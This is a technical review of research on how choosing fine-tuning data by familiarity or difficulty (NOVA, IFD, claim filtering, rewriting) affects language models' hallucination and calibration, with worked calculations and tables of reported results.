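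The training curves suggest a reason. With known examples, accuracy on the OpenBookQA test set levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. This can happen because the standard training loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in answers it already gets right. For example, raising the probability of the right option from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the answer. Once the model has learned the format, known examples do little except raise its confidence in this way, and it also becomes more confident on test questions that it gets wrong.

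Unknown examples keep the loss high for longer because the model has to change its answer to reduce it. In the runs on unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together. When the model was trained on a random OpenBookQA sample of the same size, which mixed known and unknown examples, ECE stayed between the values for the two pure sets throughout training.

Training on known examples also made confidence less useful for spotting mistakes. On questions from outside the training domain, models trained on known examples averaged above 85% confidence for both right and wrong answers. After 600 steps, their AUROC for separating the two was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for models trained on unknown examples. Rescaling all the confidence scores can correct general overconfidence, but it can't make the scores better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

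In a multiple-choice test, an "unknown" question is one that the model never answers correctly in 160 samples. A model that guessed evenly among four options would almost certainly be right at least once, so a model that never is must strongly favour a wrong option. Training on such questions directly penalises this misplaced confidence, which may explain much of the benefit. A model asked for an obscure birthplace may have no strongly favoured wrong answer to correct. The MedMCQA result shows that the pattern isn't limited to multiple choice, but the effect could well differ in size for open factual questions.

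### Why deleting familiar data was not enough

If known examples cause overconfidence, the simplest remedy is to remove some of them. When Wang and colleagues deleted 25% of the known examples, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA. Accuracy rose on both. They suspect that the right amount to delete depends on the dataset.

Another likely reason is that the deletion barely changed the mix of known and unknown examples. The reported error rates for identifying known examples imply that, averaged over training, the model could answer roughly 92% of the ARC-Challenge training questions and 96% of those in OpenBookQA. If all of these count as known, deleting a quarter of them lowers the known share only to about 90% and 95%. The deletion also shrinks the dataset by nearly a quarter, which changes how much training the model gets. The experiment therefore tests the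 effect of using less data more than the effect of using a less familiar mix.

A larger deletion would change the mix but leave little to train on. To reach an even split on ARC-Challenge, a developer would have to drop about 84% of its 1,119 training questions, leaving around 180. The six-ratio experiment avoided this problem by holding the dataset size constant, but developers who start from a mostly familiar dataset can't do that without finding more unfamiliar examples. Wang and colleagues concluded that known examples need a different training loss.

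### How keeping only likely answers sharpens a model

A simple calculation, based on the training loss rather than on measurements, shows how selection itself can create overconfidence. Suppose a model gives its first, second and third choices probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on one kind of question. It is well calibrated, so these choices are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

First, suppose a developer samples answers from the model and trains it on all of them, without any selection. The samples follow the model's own probabilities, so their pushes on the weights cancel out on average:

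$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1. The expected gradient is zero only at the start of training. Once the weights change, the stored answers are no longer samples from the current model, and repeated passes can push the model towards whichever answer it happened to sample.

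Now suppose the developer keeps only the likeliest answer to each question. For answer *k*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

where *q<sub>k</sub>* is the share of training answers that are answer *k*. The first choice now makes up all of the training data, so the three gradients are −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. Training raises the first choice's score and lowers the other two, and it keeps doing so until the first choice has almost all the probability. The model still gives the same answer and is still right 60% of the time, but its confidence has risen from 60% to nearly 100%.

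*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this sharpening: tilting a model towards the responses it is already most certain of. GRAPE also keeps the most likely response, but it chooses from a fixed pool that includes responses from other models, so the calculation applies to it only loosely.

Checking answers for correctness sometimes helps, depending on which correct answers remain. The table extends the calculation under the assumption that the model can't tell these questions apart, so it learns the same split for all of them and applies it to new questions.

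| Answers kept for training | Share of first, second and third choices | Final confidence in the top answer | Accuracy of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 60%, 30%, 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Likeliest answer only | 100%, 0%, 0% | Nearly 100% | 60% |
| Likeliest answer, if correct | 100%, 0%, 0% | Nearly 100% | 60% |
| All correct samples | 78%, 20%, 2% | 78% | 60% |
| One correct answer to every question | 60%, 30%, 10% | 60% | 60% |
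| One correct answer, only where the first choice is wrong | 0%, 75%, 25% | 75% | 30% |

Keeping only questions where the model's most likely answer is correct removes every false statement from the training data but doesn't improve calibration on new questions, because none of the remaining examples trains the model to be less confident in its most likely answer. Keeping all correct samples is better, but the model produces more of them for easy questions, so its most likely answers are still overrepresented. The problem disappears only if every question contributes equally, including those where the correct answer was the model's second or third most likely. An ordinary dataset with one reference answer per question meets this condition without any selection.

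The third row also corresponds roughly to training on only known examples, and the last row to training on only unknown ones. If training fully fits the unknown examples, the model switches to its second choice and becomes overconfident in it. Before that point, its confidence in the first choice falls, which would make a well-calibrated model underconfident but would help a model that began overconfident. Wang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which are often overconfident, so their results don't establish that unknown data would improve a well-calibrated base model. The calculation also can't explain the better AUROC after training on unknown data, because it treats all the questions as identical.

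### Testing the calculation

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested the zero-gradient argument with Qwen3 1.7B. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its own answers, whether or not they were correct. The standard procedure used two passes over the answers and truncated sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. The team then varied both the number of passes and the sampling method, and measured how much of its entropy the model kept from one round to the next.

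| Training on the model's own answers | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, full sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes over a random half, truncated sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, full sampling | 100.3% |

As expected from the argument, the model did not sharpen when it was trained on fresh, complete samples without repetition (last row). That result and the one in the second row each come from a single run. Repetition caused more of the sharpening than truncation did. Comparing the third and fourth rows helps to show this, because both used the same number of training steps, but in the third the model was trained on each answer twice.

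The team tested how the standard procedure affected the model's calibration on 600 separate multiple-choice questions. They first corrected its original overconfidence by dividing its raw scores by a constant, known as the temperature. After five rounds, accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but average confidence was 4.9 points above accuracy. Accuracy among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

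In another run, which comes close to selecting data by likelihood, Sumit and colleagues trained on the half of the answers in which the model was most confident. The resulting model was 4.6 points overconfident, while models trained on a random half for the same number of steps were 0.3 points underconfident on average. The direction agrees with the calculation, but one run with a small model is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

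Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers had the opposite effect and left the model 19 points underconfident. Some of those references must have contradicted what the model would have said, so the result is consistent with the idea that unfamiliar answers lower confidence. A poorly calibrated starting model can hide this effect. The same training lowered the ECE of the original, overconfident model by 7.2 points, so it would have looked like an improvement without the initial correction.

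Stable entropy doesn't guarantee good calibration. The model that trained once on full samples kept the same entropy in its written answers but ended up 7.3 points underconfident on the multiple-choice test. The calculation describes how training changes probabilities for the same kind of question, and those changes may not carry over to another format.

### Fewer false answers with too much confidence

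Since error rates and calibration can move in opposite directions, a developer may have to choose between fewer false answers and more honest confidence. Two invented models illustrate the choice:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | False answers per 100 | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained on familiar data | 80% | 95% | 20 | 15 points |
| B, trained on unfamiliar data | 70% | 72% | 30 | 2 points |

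Model A makes fewer false statements than model B, but its confidence is a less accurate guide to how often it is wrong. Model A's numbers are plausible. After ordinary fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, Wang and colleagues' Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 84.8% and an ECE of 11.2 points, which implies an average confidence of about 96% if the model was overconfident throughout.

Which model is safer depends on how people use it. Someone who accepts every answer gets fewer errors from model A. Suppose instead that a company sends any answer with confidence below 90% to a human reviewer, and that each model gives every answer its average confidence. Model A's 20 errors all get through because none of its answers are reviewed. The reviewer catches model B's 30 errors, but only by checking every answer. To review only the doubtful answers, the company needs confidence scores that separate right answers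 from wrong ones, and the averages in the table don't show whether either model's scores do this.

Sharpening can reduce a model's false answers while making it overconfident. In the earlier example, answers sampled from the calibrated model are right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, and their average confidence is also 46%. After training on only the most likely answers, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer and is right 60% of the time. Its false answers fall from 54% to 40%, but its confidence is now about 40 points too high.

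The two problems also differ in how easily developers can fix them. Model A is already more accurate than model B, and if developers can rescale its confidence from 95% to 80%, it will also be well calibrated. Rescaling can't correct the ten extra questions that model B gets wrong. This favours familiar data, provided that the correction works on the questions users ask. Sumit and colleagues undid most of the drift in their experiments without labelled answers, by choosing the temperature that restored the average entropy of the calibrated starting model. After training with half reference answers, this reduced ECE from 19.2 to 7.4 points.

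Wang and colleagues had less success with an ordinary temperature correction, which requires labelled examples. On OpenBookQA, it reduced ECE only from 11.2 to 9.9 points. When they trained on HotpotQA and chose the temperature there too, the correction raised ECE on OpenBookQA from 12.7 to 40.7 points. So a developer whose model answers many kinds of question can't assume that one correction will repair the effects of data selection.

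### Limits of the comparison

The experiments on hallucination and calibration differ in several ways, so combining their results involves some guesswork.

| | Gekhman and colleagues, on hallucination | Wang and colleagues, on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Short factual questions, answered from memory | Mostly multiple choice |
| Starting model | A base model | Models that had already gone through instruction tuning |
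| Training length | Up to 50 epochs | Training curves over 600 steps |
| Main outcome | Accuracy | ECE and accuracy |

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they removed known examples, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found that a larger share of unknown facts lowered it. The difference may come from the task. Wang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to recognise the right option, and some of the questions require reasoning as well as stored facts. A developer therefore can't treat the calibration gain in the first study and the accuracy loss in the second as a single trade-off.

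Training length may matter even more. Wang and colleagues trained for 600 steps, or about 1,200 examples counting repeats, if each step used their listed batch of two. Gekhman and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on 6,142 questions, or more than 300,000 examples counting repeats. Much of the harm from unknown facts appears only as a model fits them, so Wang and colleagues' shorter runs may have ended before it became visible.

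The calibration benefit could also fade with longer training. Once a model has memorised an unknown answer, that example is familiar, and further training can reduce its loss only by raising confidence. The model might then have both the errors that come from fitting unknown facts and the overconfidence that comes from training on known ones. To test this, researchers would need to track factual accuracy and ECE in the same runs, from the first steps until the model has fitted all the unknown examples.

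## Hallucination after training on data chosen by difficulty or by familiarity

In the experiments on unknown facts and on confidence, researchers sorted training questions by testing what the model knew. Few studies have measured false statements from models trained on ordinary instruction data chosen by a selection score. In the most direct comparison, Si and colleagues tested NOVA, their filter for keeping familiar examples, against IFD, which keeps difficult ones. Models trained on NOVA's selections were the most accurate, but those trained on IFD's selections were also usually more accurate than models trained on the full dataset. The study had no random baseline, so it is unclear how much of either gain came from using less data.

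### How NOVA scores an example

High-quality responses often come from experts or stronger models, so they may contain facts that the target model doesn't know. NOVA tries to find and drop such examples:

1. Sample ten responses to the instruction from the base model at a temperature of 0.7. A few solved examples in the prompt help to keep the responses coherent.
2. Take the last-layer activations at the final token of each response as a vector that represents its meaning, and measure how far the ten vectors spread. A small spread suggests that the model is sure of its answer.
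3. Group the responses by meaning. A small classifier checks whether two responses each imply the other, and those that do go into the same group.
4. Use the classifier again to find the group that best matches the target response, which is the one in the dataset. Record the share of the ten responses that belong to this group.
5. Divide that share by the spread to get a familiarity score, and rank the dataset by it.
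6. Rank the dataset again by quality, average the two ranks, and keep the top part, such as 5%.

In symbols, the last three steps are

$$F_{\text{res}} = \frac{k_{\text{target}}}{K}, \qquad F_{\text{familiarity}} = \frac{F_{\text{res}}}{F_{\text{ins}}}, \qquad R_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{\text{familiarity}} + R_{\text{quality}}\big)$$

where *K* is the number of sampled responses, *k*<sub>target</sub> is the size of the matching group, *F*<sub>ins</sub> is the spread and each *R* is a rank.

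Suppose the model answers the question about Tanzania's capital with Dodoma six times, Dar es Salaam three times and Arusha once. If the dataset's response is Dodoma, *F*<sub>res</sub> is 0.6, and if it is Dar es Salaam, *F*<sub>res</sub> is 0.3. If it is Mwanza, it matches no group. The printed formula doesn't cover that case, but the paper's explanation implies a score of zero. Because NOVA measures agreement with the model rather than truth, the false response Dar es Salaam would score 1 if the model always gave that answer.

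The quality score comes from a separate small model trained to predict how much language experts had revised each of 3,751 Alpaca examples. In a test on 100 pairs of responses, the model picked the better response 92% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

The matching step works best when an instruction has one short answer. Two good accounts of the French Revolution would rarely imply each other, so an open-ended request will tend to score low even if the model knows everything in the response. The Alpaca examples that Si and colleagues print fit this pattern. The most familiar asks for the opposite of "assured" and has the response "Doubtful", while the least familiar asks for five songs for a summer party. When the quality score is included, the lowest-ranked example is a sentence of general advice on impressing a customer, which contains hardly any facts.

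IFD has the opposite tendency, since its highest-ranked examples are mostly requests for stories. Comparing the two filters therefore partly means comparing open-ended tasks with closed ones.

### The spread of ten vectors in 4,096 dimensions

NOVA treats the ten vectors *e*<sub>i</sub> as draws from a multivariate normal distribution and measures their spread by its differential entropy, which extends entropy to continuous quantities:

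$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(e_i-\mu)(e_i-\mu)^{\top}, \qquad F_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + G, \qquad G = \tfrac{d}{2}\,(\log 2\pi + 1)$$

Here μ is the mean vector, Σ is the covariance matrix and *d* is the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 for Llama 3 8B.

This formula can't work as written. Ten vectors vary around their mean in at most nine directions, so at least 4,087 of the matrix's 4,096 eigenvalues are zero. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so it is zero for every instruction, and its logarithm is minus infinity. The paper doesn't mention a correction. Its next line replaces log det Σ with the sum of the eigenvalues, although the correct replacement is the sum of their logarithms:

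$$F_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i + G$$

This version is always finite. It also fits the paper's statement that *F*<sub>ins</sub> is close to *G* for a familiar instruction, which would be false with logarithms. The team may have computed this version, but then the measure is the total variance of the vectors plus a constant, not an entropy.

The constant *G* is also so large that differences in variance may barely change *F*<sub>ins</sub>. With 4,096 dimensions, *G* is about 5,812. If the total variance is 200 for one instruction and 400 for another, *F*<sub>ins</sub> is 5,912 for the first and 6,012 for the second, a difference of under 2%. *F*<sub>res</sub> changes in steps of 0.1. Unless the variances run into the thousands, the spread would do little more than break ties between examples with the same *F*<sub>res</sub>. Such ties are probably common, because *F*<sub>res</sub>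 has only eleven possible values, but the spread can't separate examples whose *F*<sub>res</sub> is zero.

The usual correction comes from work on detecting hallucinations. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which Si and colleagues cite, uses a matrix of only 10 by 10, with one row and column per response. It adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry, which makes the determinant positive, and averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, uses the same constant in its version.

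Adding that constant to NOVA's larger matrix would change its 4,087 zero eigenvalues to 0.001, and their logarithms would push *F*<sub>ins</sub> down to about −8,300. Dividing by a negative number would reverse the ranking and put the least familiar examples first. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose a measure of spread that stays positive, and different choices could select different data.

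### Biographies, long answers and instruction following

Si and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three epochs on 5%, 10%, 15% or all of either Alpaca or Alpaca-GPT-4. They scored 500 biographies and 240 LongFact answers for factual precision. They also used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades responses to 80 requests.

| Training data | Biographies, Alpaca | Biographies, Alpaca-GPT-4 | LongFact, Alpaca | LongFact, Alpaca-GPT-4 | MT-Bench, Alpaca | MT-Bench, Alpaca-GPT-4 |
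|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 42.4 | 41.9 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 51.9 | 64.3 |
| IFD, 5% | 48.1 | 46.7 | 83.9 | 82.0 | 60.1 | 65.0 |
| IFD, 10% | 43.2 | 43.6 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 57.2 | 65.0 |
| IFD, 15% | 42.2 | 42.9 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 56.0 | 62.3 |
| NOVA, 5% | 50.3 | 50.5 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 60.5 | 64.6 |
| NOVA, 10% | 46.8 | 48.1 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| NOVA, 15% | 45.9 | 46.9 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 57.2 | 64.5 |

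When both methods selected the same number of examples, NOVA beat IFD by 2.2 to 4.5 points on biographies and by 2.4 to 5.7 points on LongFact, while their MT-Bench scores were mostly close. These equal-size comparisons are the study's best evidence that the choice of examples matters.

NOVA's lead also held for other models. After training on 5% of Alpaca, the first LLaMA 7B scored 43.6 on biographies with NOVA's selection and 40.2 with IFD's, while Qwen2 7B scored 49.1 and 44.2. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 60.9 with NOVA's 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4 and 53.7 with the full dataset, but the team didn't report an IFD result at that size.

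Another test supplied passages with each question, so the model didn't have to rely on memory, and GPT-4o graded the answers against references. Models trained on 5%, 10% and 15% of Alpaca averaged 44.8, 47.0 and 48.4 when NOVA selected the data, and 41.4, 42.9 and 44.9 when IFD did. A model trained on the full dataset averaged 39.9. Accuracy rose as the selected subset grew, whereas on biographies it fell. This may be because damage to stored facts matters less when the prompt contains the answer.

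A model can raise its FActScore while making more errors in total. Multiplying the scores by the average number of facts per biography gives rough counts:

| Training data | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, full | 17.1 | 7.3 | 9.8 |
| Alpaca, IFD 5% | 21.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Alpaca, NOVA 5% | 17.9 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Alpaca-GPT-4, full | 32.0 | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| Alpaca-GPT-4, IFD 5% | 39.2 | 18.3 | 20.9 |
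| Alpaca-GPT-4, NOVA 5% | 33.8 | 17.1 | 16.7 |

The IFD models wrote longer biographies than the full-data models, with more true statements and slightly more false ones. NOVA reduced both the number of false statements and their share. IFD's result counts as an improvement if readers care more about how reliable each statement is than about how many false ones they read.

### Does selecting for quality encourage hallucination?

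Si and colleagues argue that quality filters, in which they include IFD, can select expert-level facts that the model doesn't know and so encourage hallucination, especially on LongFact. Their comparisons with training on the full dataset give this little support. The model trained on the 5% of Alpaca selected by IFD beat the full-data model by 5.7 points on biographies and 0.8 on LongFact. With 10% and 15%, every difference was below one point.

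The study also tested two other quality filters. CaR combines quality with variety, and Nuggets favours examples that improve a model's performance on other tasks when they appear in its prompt. Using these two filters and IFD at three sizes on two datasets gave 18 models. Of these, 17 beat the full-data model on biographies and 12 beat it on LongFact, where the largest drop was 0.9 points.

A weaker form of the argument could still be right. Quality filters may keep more unfamiliar facts than NOVA does, and so lose part of the possible gain. But the team did not count the unknown facts in any of the subsets. IFD's lower scores could also come from its preference for open-ended tasks, or from training the model to write longer answers with more obscure detail.

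### Familiarity without the quality score

The team removed or replaced parts of NOVA, using 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B throughout.

| Method | Biographies | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete NOVA | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| Without the spread of the vectors | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| Without the match to the target response | 48.3 | 63.8 |
| Familiarity only, no quality score | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Quality score only | 43.7 | 65.2 |
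| Perplexity in place of the spread | 48.4 | 62.2 |
| Word overlap in place of the spread | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| OpenAI embeddings in place of the spread | 49.8 | 63.9 |
| Full dataset, no selection | 41.9 | 64.3 |

Selecting only for familiarity gave the highest accuracy on biographies, 13.7 points above training on the full dataset, but the MT-Bench score fell by 15.7 points. Also selecting for quality restored instruction following but lowered accuracy on biographies by about 5 points.

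Part of the 55.6 may come from shorter answers. If the filter keeps many one-word responses such as "Doubtful", the model may learn to write brief biographies that contain only the facts it is most likely to get right. FActScore doesn't penalise missing facts, and the paper gives no fact count for this model, so readers can't check whether this happened. The low MT-Bench score would also fit this explanation.

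The perplexity row uses the average perplexity of ten responses that the model wrote, not the perplexity of the response in the dataset, so it doesn't show how an ordinary low-perplexity filter would affect hallucination. Si and colleagues didn't test such a filter. Perplexity recovered only 0.8 of the 2.9 points that NOVA lost without the spread measure. Chen and colleagues found a related weakness when they used several measures to detect wrong answers. Perplexity did best on TriviaQA, where answers are usually one or two words, but poorly on two datasets with longer answers.

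Consistency checks also miss false answers that a model repeats with full confidence. Chen and colleagues call these self-consistent hallucinations and try to reduce them by clipping extreme activations, which NOVA does not do.

### Less data or better data?

The study does not compare its selected subsets with random subsets of the same size. All its selected models trained on far fewer examples than the full-data model. With the paper's three epochs and batch size of 16, the full dataset takes about 9,750 weight updates and a 5% subset about 490. The harm from unknown facts depends on how many of them a model fits, so much shorter training could reduce hallucination whichever examples a filter chose.

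Several results suggest that the size of the subset matters. Accuracy on biographies fell steadily as the subset grew from 5% to 15%, for both IFD and NOVA on both datasets. CaR, Nuggets and IFD use quite different criteria, yet they scored similarly with 5% of Alpaca (47.9, 48.2 and 48.1) and with 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4 (46.9, 47.2 and 46.7). If we use these filters in place of the missing baseline, NOVA's advantage shrinks from 7.9 to 2.2 points on Alpaca and from 8.6 to 3.6 on Alpaca-GPT-4.

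Two other subsets, however, show that training on less data doesn't automatically give the larger gains. Using only the quality score to select 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4 gave 43.7, just 1.8 points above the full dataset. Running NOVA at a temperature of zero, where all ten responses are identical and their spread carries no information, gave 43.6. But the quality score influenced both selections, so neither subset is random. If the score favoured unfamiliar facts, it could have cancelled a benefit of shorter training.

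The effect of size also varies between models. For the first LLaMA 7B, NOVA's scores on biographies were almost the same for the three subset sizes, at 43.6, 43.2 and 44.1. A random subset of Alpaca might score anywhere from about the level of the full dataset to about that of IFD, and only a direct test could narrow that range.

In an experiment on general ability, Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 random examples from Alpaca-GPT-4. Its average score was 66.8, compared with 64.0 after training on the full dataset. Training on 10,000 examples chosen by IFD gave 67.2. Without the random baseline, the whole 3.2-point gain over the full dataset would appear to come from IFD, which beat random selection by only 0.4 points.

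### MMLU and TruthfulQA after IFD selection

In the original IFD study, Li and colleagues tested knowledge with MMLU and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions. Selection seems to have reduced the first LLaMA 7B's knowledge compared with training on full Alpaca, but the comparison with the random control changes that interpretation.

| Base model | Training data | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
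|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Full Alpaca | 41.73 | 39.55 |
| LLaMA 7B | IFD, 5% | 36.51 | 38.33 |
| LLaMA 7B | Random, 5% | 32.90 | 36.67 |
| LLaMA 7B | Low IFD, 5% | 34.83 | 35.25 |
| LLaMA 7B | Highest loss, 5% | 35.41 | 26.67 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Full Alpaca | 47.02 | 40.98 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | IFD, 5% | 44.19 | 40.62 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | Full Alpaca | 54.05 | 41.49 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | IFD, 5% | 55.65 | 42.82 |

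LLaMA 7B scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU and 1.2 lower on TruthfulQA when trained on data selected by IFD than when trained on the full dataset. With randomly selected data, it scored 8.8 and 2.9 points lower. The drop therefore seems to come from training on few examples, and IFD avoided about two fifths of it on MMLU and more than half on TruthfulQA. When the team also trained LLaMA 7B on 10% of WizardLM, MMLU fell from 37.75 to 33.08 and TruthfulQA from 42.90 to 41.41, but there was no random subset of WizardLM for comparison.

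With LLaMA 2 13B, both scores were higher than the full-data results at 5%, 10% and 15% of the data. With LLaMA 2 7B, MMLU fell by 2.8 points at 5% but by less than a point at 10% and 15%. The larger model may need fewer examples to handle the test format. These experiments had no random subset for comparison either, so the 13B model's gains don't show that IFD makes models more truthful.

Training on the highest-perplexity subset left the TruthfulQA score 10 points below that of random selection. The MMLU score was 2.5 points above that of random selection, so a general loss of knowledge is an unlikely cause. The selected responses may have contained more errors, or their odd style may have changed which answer options the model chose. This result comes from one run with an old model, but it agrees with the poor results of high-perplexity selection on other tests.

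Li, Wang and colleagues report a better-controlled result for knowledge, averaged over five runs. They further trained instruction-tuned models on 10,000 examples from each of three pools. The third pool, CoT, contains 100,000 examples with worked reasoning.

| Starting model | Pool | Full pool | Random | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca-GPT-4 | 57.63 | 57.07 | 59.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | WizardLM | 54.20 | 56.89 | 57.73 |
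| Llama 3 8B | CoT | 47.60 | 47.00 | 56.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca-GPT-4 | 65.38 | 66.80 | 66.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | WizardLM | 64.00 | 64.00 | 65.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CoT | 59.23 | 58.12 | 59.37 |

IFD beat random selection on knowledge tests in five of the six cases, usually by less than 3 points. In these settings, choosing difficult examples does not seem to have harmed the models' knowledge. Ivison and colleagues found the reverse on MMLU with a much larger selection, so the result doesn't hold at every scale. Knowledge tests are also an incomplete guide to hallucination, because they measure how many questions a model gets right but not what it makes up in a long answer.

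### The missing measurements of confidence

Si and colleagues measured confidence on a very small sample, the 15 LongFact answers with the lowest factual scores from each model trained on Alpaca-GPT-4 data. The average perplexity of these answers was 1.22 for the full-data model, 1.32 for IFD and 1.42 for NOVA, equivalent to length-normalised probabilities of roughly 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70. Si and colleagues conclude that NOVA makes models less overconfident in false statements.

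That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The team didn't report the same figure for accurate answers, so the NOVA model may have been less confident about everything. Each model also had its own 15 worst answers, which may have covered different topics. Even a poor LongFact answer can contain many true statements, and its perplexity is averaged over all tokens, including those that carry no facts. Shorter training could also explain the higher perplexity, since token probabilities tend to rise with training whether or not answers improve. The models trained on 5% subsets, including IFD's, all had higher perplexity on this test than the model trained on the full dataset.

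A literature search found no study that reports ECE after selection by IFD, *Superfiltering* or perplexity. The search terms did not include GRAPE, but GRAPE's original experiments did not measure calibration. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who computed ECE after sorting examples by what the model knew, not by a selection score. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* measured ECE after training on two widely used instruction datasets, Tülu 3 and OpenHermes, but did not compare selected subsets of them.

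That study does suggest a way selection could affect calibration other than through familiarity. It links good calibration to variety in the model's internal representations of prompts, and notes that fine-tuning can reduce this variety. If this explanation is right, a filter that keeps a narrow range of tasks could worsen calibration even if the facts in them are new to the model. This is worth testing because IFD selects mostly a few kinds of request.

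Work on truthfulness has started to separate some of the causes of hallucination. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares training documents written by people with documents the model generated. It then removes claims that a filter flags as wrong, merges the remaining claims into a training set and measures how often the tuned model hallucinates. It varies the source of the text and the filter separately, which the comparison of IFD with NOVA does not do. However, its filters detect false claims, so it doesn't test difficulty scores.

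The gap matters most for GRAPE and other methods that favour likely responses, because published accuracy scores would not reveal any sharpening they cause.

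## Reweighting, rewriting and separate losses instead of discarding data

A filter that selects whole examples has to keep or drop all the facts in a response together. Becker and colleagues tested Open Assistant responses claim by claim, and the responses averaged 18.5 claims each. Claims outside their Qwen base model's knowledge were so widely scattered that only 1,127 of the 3,467 responses had none. Dropping the rest would discard two thirds of the responses to remove the unknown claims, which make up an eighth of the total.

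Dropping either familiar or unfamiliar examples also has drawbacks. A model can make more false statements once it fits facts it didn't know, while training on mostly familiar data can make it overconfident. Several methods instead keep nearly all the instructions and change what the model learns from each one.

### Removing single claims

In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested how unfamiliar claims in training data affect a model's answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers full of obscure details. Training on the full dataset instead of 10% of it lowered the factual precision of biographies the model wrote from 56.5% to 50.2%.

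GPT-4o split each training answer into claims, and the researchers used the base model's token probabilities to estimate its uncertainty about each one. They removed the most uncertain quarter of the claims and had GPT-4o join the rest into new answers. Models trained on these answers made more accurate statements, but a judge told to ignore truthfulness rated their answers less helpful. Adding LIMA's examples to the training data made the models' statements less accurate and their answers more helpful. Because the cutoff always removes a quarter of the claims, a model that knows more would lose as many as one that knows less.

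Their alternative, UNIT, keeps the original answer and adds a list of its uncertain claims, so the tuned model learns to end its answers with a warning. The warnings were barely related to errors. The average of the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged was 50.5% to 54.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the best cutoff on this uncertainty measure reached only about 62%.

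### Rewriting responses to fit the model's knowledge

Becker and colleagues compared the claim filter with FLAME (Lin et al., 2024), Evidence Rewrite and Recall Rewrite on the same data. FLAME and Evidence Rewrite start from answers the base model generates. The claim filter and Recall Rewrite start from the dataset's response and estimate which parts the model knows.

| Method | Starting response | Claims it removes |
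|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The base model's own, if the instruction calls for facts | None |
| Claim filter | The dataset's | The most uncertain, by token probability |
| Evidence Rewrite | The base model's own, if the instruction calls for facts | Those that Wikipedia doesn't support |
| Recall Rewrite | The dataset's | Those the base model can't recall consistently |

Recall Rewrite uses the test described earlier, in which the base model answers five questions about each claim. A stronger model then deletes the unknown claims and edits the remaining text so that it reads smoothly. If too little is left to answer the instruction, the stronger model writes a refusal, as it did for 302 examples.

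The team trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model for five epochs on each version. They tested the resulting models on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, where the task is to describe 500 people, places and other entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The percentages below exclude refusals.

| Training data | WildHalu, refusals | WildHalu, supported claims | WildHalu, share supported | Biographies, refusals | Biographies, supported claims | Biographies, share supported |
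|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Claim filter | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME did not help, probably because the base model's own answers contain errors and FLAME doesn't check them. Recall Rewrite gave the most reliable statements but halved the number of true claims, while the claim filter reduced that number very little. The figures imply about 9,000 false claims in the biographies after training on the original responses, 6,100 with the filter and 2,000 with Recall Rewrite.

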